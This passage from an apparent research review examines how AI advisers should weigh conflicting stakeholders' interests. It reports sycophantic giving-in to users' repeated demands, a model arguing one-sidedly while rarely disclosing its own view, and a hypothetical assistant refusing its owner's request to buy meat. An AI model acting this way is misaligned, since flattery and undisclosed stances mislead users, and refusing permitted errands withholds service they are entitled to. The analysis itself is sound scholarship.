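| Average score | 0.21 | 0.14 |

Multiplying the scores may make the average look worse than the behaviour is, since a reply that holds firm for excellent reasons scores 0 if it doesn't also acknowledge its own limits. The user's claim was broadly correct in a third of the conversations, so moving towards it was not always a mistake. Vishwarupe and colleagues call their rates of reasoned change upper bounds, but the true rates are more likely to be higher than reported, because their coders counted ambiguous cases as giving in.

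These results seem to conflict with Park's. Claude Haiku 4.5 reversed its recommendation in one of 60 cases, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, a larger model of the same generation, moved towards the user's position in nearly three quarters of conversations. The tests differ in almost every respect, including the topics, the format of the answers and what counts as a change. Still, a model that keeps its recommendation when a prompt mentions angry shareholders may give way when a user repeats a demand. The study measured ordinary assistants, so it shows how rarely they make disagreement explicit, but not whether people decide better when an assistant does.

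### What developers' rules say

OpenAI publishes its intentions for its models in the Model Spec. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) lists five values underlying the current version: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Care includes attending to the circumstances of those affected.

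The Spec also contains a chain of command for conflicting instructions. OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within both. This helps when a developer and a user want different things, but most stakeholders give the model no instructions. If a municipality asks a model to compare energy plans, the people who would live beside the turbines are neither developers nor users. The model is meant to consider their interests through care and harm minimisation, but this doesn't settle how much weight those interests should have against the municipality's aims.

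Worked examples could help to settle this, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds that many of the spec's new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. He considers the new spec close to the old one in philosophy and practice.

In 2025, OpenAI also surveyed more than 1,000 people worldwide on how its models should behave. They largely agreed with the Spec, and OpenAI changed some rules where they didn't. The survey doesn't settle whether a company has the authority to set everyone's defaults. Approval of general rules also doesn't show how a model trained on them will rank employees' interests against customers'.

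Outsiders can test whether a model has stakeholder priorities of its own only through its behaviour. GPT-5.6 Terra disclosed a view of its own in 9 per cent of the replies in which it argued one-sidedly against the user, which is hard to reconcile with a commitment to transparency. That figure does not cover the October update. So and Imas recommend that organisations keep a task fixed, vary whether the supervisor's incentive fits or conflicts with the organisation's interests, and measure how much the advice changes. Park adds that organisations should repeat such tests whenever the developer updates the model, because an update can change its priorities without notice.

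## What does alignment mean when no value system has authority?

An organisation can test whose interests a language model puts first, but testing can't determine whose interests it should put first. Alignment with a single stakeholder is easy to define. When stakeholders disagree and none has authority over the rest, researchers use at least six definitions of alignment, and the same advice can be aligned under one and misaligned under another.

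### Six definitions

Many researchers combine the stakeholders' value systems into one and call advice aligned if it follows from that combined system. They choose the system with the smallest overall distance from everyone's own or, under minimal decision divergence, the one whose rankings of options are closest to the stakeholders' rankings. Baum and Slavkovik observe in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* that alignment methods often combine people's views implicitly.

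A stricter test counts advice as aligned if the value system behind it lies within every stakeholder's tolerance, so that nobody has grounds to reject it. Sometimes no advice can pass. For example, if two stakeholders' value systems are 8 apart and each stakeholder tolerates a distance of 3, no value system is close enough to both.

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, looks at where the advice comes from instead of how close it is to anyone's values. On this account, a system is aligned if it follows principles that people selected by a fair process. Gabriel starts from what the philosopher John Rawls called the fact of reasonable pluralism. Even someone who had discovered the true morality couldn't convince everyone else by evidence and reasoning alone, so building it into a powerful system would impose it on people who reasonably disagree. Gabriel describes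 three ways to find fair principles:

- Look for an overlapping consensus, meaning principles that people already accept for different reasons. Human rights are the main candidate.
- Ask what people would choose behind Rawls's veil of ignorance, where they don't know their own moral beliefs or their place in society.
- Let people debate and vote.

In later work with Geoff Keeling, Gabriel treats the principles that fair processes produce as "the appropriate target for alignment", according to a University of Oxford talk abstract.

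Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that a system is aligned if it meets the standards appropriate to its social role, and that those standards should be "negotiated and agreed upon by all relevant stakeholders". People who want different energy plans might still agree that a planning adviser must report costs honestly and list everyone who would bear them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues expect many systems with different standards rather than one system that serves the combined preferences of humanity.

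LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, argues that a sufficiently complex system can be aligned only to some degree and only with particular principals. In economics, principals are people who delegate a task to an agent, and LaCroix extends the term to people the system affects. LaCroix reasons that the more people one includes, the fewer specific preferences they all share, until they have in common only words such as "justice", which are too vague to guide a machine. LaCroix makes an exception for narrow systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, because its goal is precise and few people have a direct stake in it.

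Gabriel would dispute that people who share few preferences therefore have no shared standard, since people who want different things may all accept a ban on torture. But a review of 84 AI ethics codes, which Gabriel discusses, partly supports LaCroix. The codes converged on five principles, including transparency and fairness, but differed substantially on what those principles meant.

*Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2026), a review of 172 papers, gives the broadest definition. It defines alignment as an ongoing process between humans and autonomous agents. The process aims to express abstract values and put them into practice in varied contexts, while managing both sides' cognitive limits and balancing the conflicting ethical and political demands of different groups. One person coded the papers, which date from November 2023 or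 earlier, and read 85 in full. The team favoured papers on implementation over governance when selecting those 85, which may be why the definition requires balance without specifying who decides what balance is fair.

### A stakeholder who wants to harm another

Suppose ten villagers are choosing a site for a wind turbine, and one possible site is beside a family's house. Each villager gives the family's peace and quiet a weight from −1 to 1. Nine give it 0.8. The tenth wants to drive the family out and gives it −1.

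If the system looks for the closest combined value, the result depends on *p*, which sets how heavily large disagreements count. The median (*p* = 1) is 0.8 and the mean (*p* = 2) is 0.62. The midpoint of the extremes (*p* = infinity) is −0.1, so the supposedly egalitarian setting gives the family's peace a slightly negative value. The median favors the family only because their enemy is outnumbered, and it would be −1 if six of the ten villagers were hostile.

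A rule based on tolerances lets the hostile villager reject any plan that spares the family. If the system forms groups instead, it puts this villager in a separate group and recommends the site beside the house.

Fair principles do better, provided they restrict what people can ask for. Gabriel mentions John Stuart Mill's harm principle, under which people may act as they wish unless they harm someone else. People behind the veil of ignorance would not know whether they belonged to the family, so they would have reason to adopt a limit like this. A simple vote does not protect people from a hostile majority, and Gabriel accepts that AI may need to refuse to support oppressive practices even where they are popular. But the harm principle needs interpretation, since the turbine will disturb someone wherever it goes. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) adds that any such rules raise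 the question of who should set them, and proposes a fair process of social deliberation.

Standards for a role can exclude the hostile villager's wish directly, because helping one resident hurt another is not part of a planning adviser's job. But if all relevant stakeholders must agree to the standards, the hostile villager can veto the one that excludes this wish. The definition works only if it discounts unreasonable refusals, and someone has to decide which refusals are unreasonable.

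By LaCroix's definition, advice to build beside the house is aligned with the hostile villager and misaligned with the family. This is accurate, but it gives the adviser no reason to side with the family. The review's definition has a similar gap, because it doesn't distinguish demands that deserve balancing from those that don't.

### People who are affected but absent

Someone who isn't in the data adds nothing to a sum of distances, so the combined value system is the same whether a plan affects ten absent people or ten million. Tolerances don't solve this, because a person who has reported no tolerance can't reject anything, and the system will treat them as if they had consented.

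Adding a representative helps only after someone has decided whom to represent. In *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Seth Baum argues that designers must decide this before the system runs and can't leave it to the AI. Designers whose approach doesn't combine people's views must also decide whom to count, for instance whether to include future generations.

The veil of ignorance handles absent people best, because the designer of the exercise can also hide which generation or country participants belong to. Gabriel also points out that principles can protect people not yet born, whereas a system that follows present preferences will protect them only if people alive today care about them. Absent people can't take part in a real debate or vote, so these methods have the same weakness as the data.

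The standards that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose have to be agreed, but people who will be born in 2080 can't negotiate the standards for an energy adviser. One could ask what they would agree to, but the standard would then rest on somebody's guess about them rather than their consent.

LaCroix's definition at least makes the omission visible, because it requires a report to name the people a system is aligned with. LaCroix wants institutions through which affected communities can contest a system and have it corrected. That would help a patient who was left out of a consultation, but not someone who hasn't been born. The review's definition refers to the demands of different groups, but absent people don't make demands.

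### One person with much at stake

Suppose the turbine would save each of 99 households a little money but keep one person awake at night. Measures of closeness don't show how much each person would gain or lose, because they measure disagreement, not harm. Tolerances could reflect the harm if the person who would lose sleep reported a very low tolerance. But a neighbour who merely dislikes the look of the turbine could report the same tolerance, and the system couldn't tell the two apart.

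The veil of ignorance does take stakes into account, but philosophers disagree about how. Suppose each of the 99 households gains 1 unit of welfare and the sleepless resident loses 30. John Harsanyi thought that people behind the veil would maximise their expected welfare, so they would build the turbine, because the average gain is (99 − 30) ÷ 100 = 0.69. Rawls thought that they would protect whoever ends up worst off, which would rule the turbine out if that person is the sleepless resident. Gabriel tentatively leans towards Rawls. In an essay for the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, Gabriel argues that AI subject to egalitarian norms of justice requires particular attention to its effects on the worst-off. So even when everyone accepts a fair procedure, it can leave open whether to build the turbine.

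*The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, a talk that builds on Gabriel's approach, recommends adding randomness to automated decisions. It draws on John Broome's view that fairness means respecting claims in proportion to their strength. If one patient's claim to an organ were three times as strong as another's, a weighted lottery would give them chances of 75 and 25 per cent. A ranking would always give the organ to the first patient, so a system that used rankings in thousands of similar cases would never help anyone in the second patient's position. The lottery still needs a measure of how strong each claim is.

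A role standard could require the adviser to report the largest individual loss alongside the total gain. Both sides might accept that, because it doesn't settle the dispute in advance. For the same reason, the adviser could meet the standard perfectly and the village could still build the turbine. LaCroix would ask whether the advice is aligned enough, for whom and at what cost. Those questions draw attention to the sleepless resident but don't determine how much money the resident's sleep is worth. The review's definition requires the village to balance the two but gives no method for doing so.

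### The regress argument

None of these definitions avoids a choice that some stakeholder could contest. The regress argument generalises this into a reason to doubt that any single recommendation can be aligned with people who disagree:

1. When values conflict, a system needs a rule to get from several value systems to one recommendation.
2. Every such rule embodies a value. The median favours majorities, for example, and a sum of welfare lets many small gains outweigh one large loss.
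3. Stakeholders can reasonably disagree about that value too.
4. Nobody may impose a rule on people who reasonably reject it unless they have the authority to do so.
5. No stakeholder has that authority, and neither does the system's designer.
6. A procedure for choosing the rule, such as a vote, is itself a rule for combining people's views, so the same objections apply to it.

No stakeholder therefore has to accept the recommendation as aligned. Democratic procedures are supposed to justify the values in an AI system, but they contain values of their own, such as the equality of voters, which also need justification. Steingrüber and Baum (2025) call this a bootstrapping problem in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*. Gabriel acknowledges "the prospect of regress" when people have to decide how to vote on principles. Trevorrow and Ajmeri ran into the same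 problem in practice when they needed a value of *p* to combine people's opinions about *p*.

The fourth premise is the most vulnerable. It is a moral claim, so anyone who doubts that moral claims have authority should doubt it too. Steingrüber and Baum notice this problem and suggest in response that people may be much more certain that coercion needs a justification than they are about most other moral questions. That is plausible, but it implies that at least one value has enough authority to stop the regress, and others might too.

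The premise also applies only where somebody imposes something. In Steingrüber and Baum's example, an AI assistant refuses to buy meat. If its owner can easily use another assistant or go to the shop, the refusal is no more coercive than a supermarket that sells only vegan food. It becomes coercive when everyone has to shop through that assistant. Steingrüber and Baum conclude that keeping several differently aligned systems available could prevent much of the problem, even if experts chose the values in each. This works for the four friends, who can ignore an app's advice and travel separately, but not for a family living beside a turbine, who can't switch to a different village plan.

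Experts might try to fill the gap with a rule for moral uncertainty. One such rule gives each moral theory a probability, weights each theory's rating of an option by that probability, and selects the option with the highest total. Gabriel replies that people who assign different probabilities will get different answers and have no means of convincing one another. The rule also has to put rival theories on one scale, so the second premise applies to it as it does to any other rule.

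Finally, if the argument showed that an energy recommendation lacked authority, it would show the same about the council that asked for it, because no election can justify its own rules either. Yet most people accept that an elected council may decide where to build turbines. A system that advises the council doesn't need authority of its own as long as the council makes the decision, but it does if officials approve whatever it ranks first.

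### Ways to live with the regress

People who disagree about values may still agree on a procedure, perhaps for different reasons. One villager may support a vote because it treats everyone equally, and another because it is quick. The regress then stops in practice, because nobody demands further justification. But Steingrüber and Baum warn that what everyone can accept may be so minimal that it hardly constrains the system, and that adding anything stronger brings back the risk of coercion. LaCroix adds that people with more power, expertise and information will influence any real procedure more than others. Even a fair procedure could produce a rule that the software implements badly, or that nobody outside the company can check.

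Another response is to make choices that people can reverse. Someone who loses a vote on the weights this year has more reason to accept the result if they can reopen the question next year. Gabriel also argues that it would be a mistake to tie AI too closely to present morality, because people in the past accepted serious injustices as normal and we may be doing so too. The board of a transplant network can revise its weights, as the American lung policy allows, but it can't take back a lung, so the decision is final for the patient who didn't get one.

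A system can also publish its results under several rules. If they all recommend the same option, a dispute about the rules makes no difference to that decision. Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, checked how often two well-known rules disagree in three existing data sets of moral and social judgements. They disagreed in 1,521 of 98,694 cases in one, 3 of 291 in another and 89 of 12,600 in the third, which is between 0.7 and 1.5 per cent. (The paper gives the first figure as 15 per cent, but its own counts imply 1.5.)

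These low rates don't carry over to every decision. The largest data set covers only choices between supporting and opposing an action, which leaves little room for the results to differ. When Moore and colleagues generated random choices among three proposals, the rules gave different results in 17 per cent of cases. In Conitzer and colleagues' example with 23 voters, three rules produced three different winners. Publishing all three results would stop anyone from presenting one of them as simply what the voters wanted, though a council would still have to decide what to do. Whoever decides which rules to include still has some influence, so the list should include any rule that a stakeholder asks for.

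### Which compromises do people prefer?

If most people favoured the same rule, that would be a reason to use it as a default. Moore and colleagues compared the utilitarian sum, which adds up everyone's benefits, with the Nash product, which multiplies them. If groups differ in size, each group's benefit is multiplied by the group's size before being added to the sum, or raised to the power of the group's size before being multiplied into the product.

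In one of their examples, three groups of 33 people would each save some number of dollars on a medical visit:

| Proposal | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 51 | 1 | 1 | 53 | 51 |
| Two | 1 | 101 | 101 | 203 | 10,201 |
| Three | 51 | 51 | 51 | 153 | 132,651 |

Adding the groups' benefits selects proposal two, while multiplying them selects proposal three, because multiplication rewards proportional gains. Going from 1 dollar to 51 multiplies a group's benefit by 51, while going from 51 to 101 only about doubles it.

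Participants saw scenarios like this one and chose the "best compromise". The benefits were lower costs, shorter waits, shorter journeys or longer lives. Some participants saw a bar chart whose area represented the sum, some a three-dimensional chart whose volume represented the product, some both charts, and some only the numbers. The 102 participants in each condition gave 216 answers to scenarios in which the rules disagreed. Random guessing would match each rule a third of the time.

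| Answers that matched | With charts (range over three conditions) | Numbers only |
|---|---|---|
| The Nash product, when the rules disagreed | 145 to 165 of 216 (67–76%) | 116 of 216 (54%) |
| The utilitarian sum, when the rules disagreed | 24 to 38 of 216 (11–18%) | 37 of 216 (17%) |
| Both rules, when they agreed | 85 to 100 of 132 (64–76%) | 56 of 132 (42%) |

The preference for the product is large, and it held even when participants saw only the chart designed to favour the sum. The last row suggests that people found the bare numbers hard to use, so the results with charts are more informative. When the recommendations differed, participants also preferred the product to a rule that maximises the smallest benefit and to sums with an inequality penalty of any size. In earlier experiments that Moore and colleagues cite, people preferred the largest total to the best result for the worst-off.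 Together, the studies suggest that many people want a rule between these two extremes.

The product also has the technical advantage of not requiring a common unit of welfare. If one group's units count double, every proposal's product doubles and the order stays the same. But the product does require a starting point. If every group in the example had already received a reduction of 100 dollars and the calculation included it, proposal two would win by about 4.08 million to 3.44 million, although the proposals hadn't changed. Someone has to decide what counts as zero, and stakeholders may disagree about that too.

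The answers also have limits as evidence. Every group gained something under every proposal, so the experiment contained nobody like the resident who loses sleep, and the product in this form doesn't work for benefits below 1. All the participants were adults in the United States. They judged as spectators, and the group that gets 51 dollars instead of 101 may not accept what a spectator calls a good compromise. The word "compromise" may also have steered people towards even splits. Using the survey to choose a rule would mean letting a majority decide, and the regress argument gives reason to doubt that kind of step.

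### Talking instead of calculating

In all these cases, a formula takes people's values as fixed. In deliberation, people explain their reasons to each other and may change their minds. Abia and colleagues compare the two. A formula is fast, gives the same result for the same inputs, and can use existing survey data without recruiting anyone. But it may impose an outcome that nobody chose. Deliberation lets people reach a compromise voluntarily, without first stating a complete value system. But it is slow, and its outcome depends on who attends and how the discussion goes. People may suppress their doubts for the sake of unanimity, or push one another towards more extreme positions.

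Deliberation and aggregation can work together. In the Delphi method, experts answer a questionnaire anonymously over several rounds, reading a summary of all the answers before they answer again. Anonymity reduces the pressure to conform, and a calculation combines the final answers. In *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence?*, Gabriel and Franklin suggest that impartial deliberation could also identify the principles that AI systems should follow.

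Language models might make deliberation possible for larger numbers of people. The best-known test is the Habermas Machine, which Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented in 2024. Members of a small group each write an opinion on a political question. A language model drafts several statements meant to express the group's common ground, another model predicts how each member would rank them, and a voting rule selects one. The members criticise the chosen statement, and the system revises it.

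In experiments with 5,734 people in Britain, participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators in about 56 per cent of comparisons. They also found the machine's statements clearer and less biased, and the groups were less divided afterwards. LaCroix mentions the system among attempts to represent conflicting views without averaging them away.

A rate of 56 per cent is a modest lead, and the human mediators were ordinary participants, not professionals. The members never spoke to each other directly, so the experiment tested a way of drafting statements more than a conversation. The system didn't check facts, so a group could converge on a mistake. Agreeing with a paragraph is also easier than accepting a turbine beside one's house, and nobody in the experiment had to live with a decision. The regress also remains, because the machine selects the statement each group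 sees using a voting rule that the participants didn't choose.
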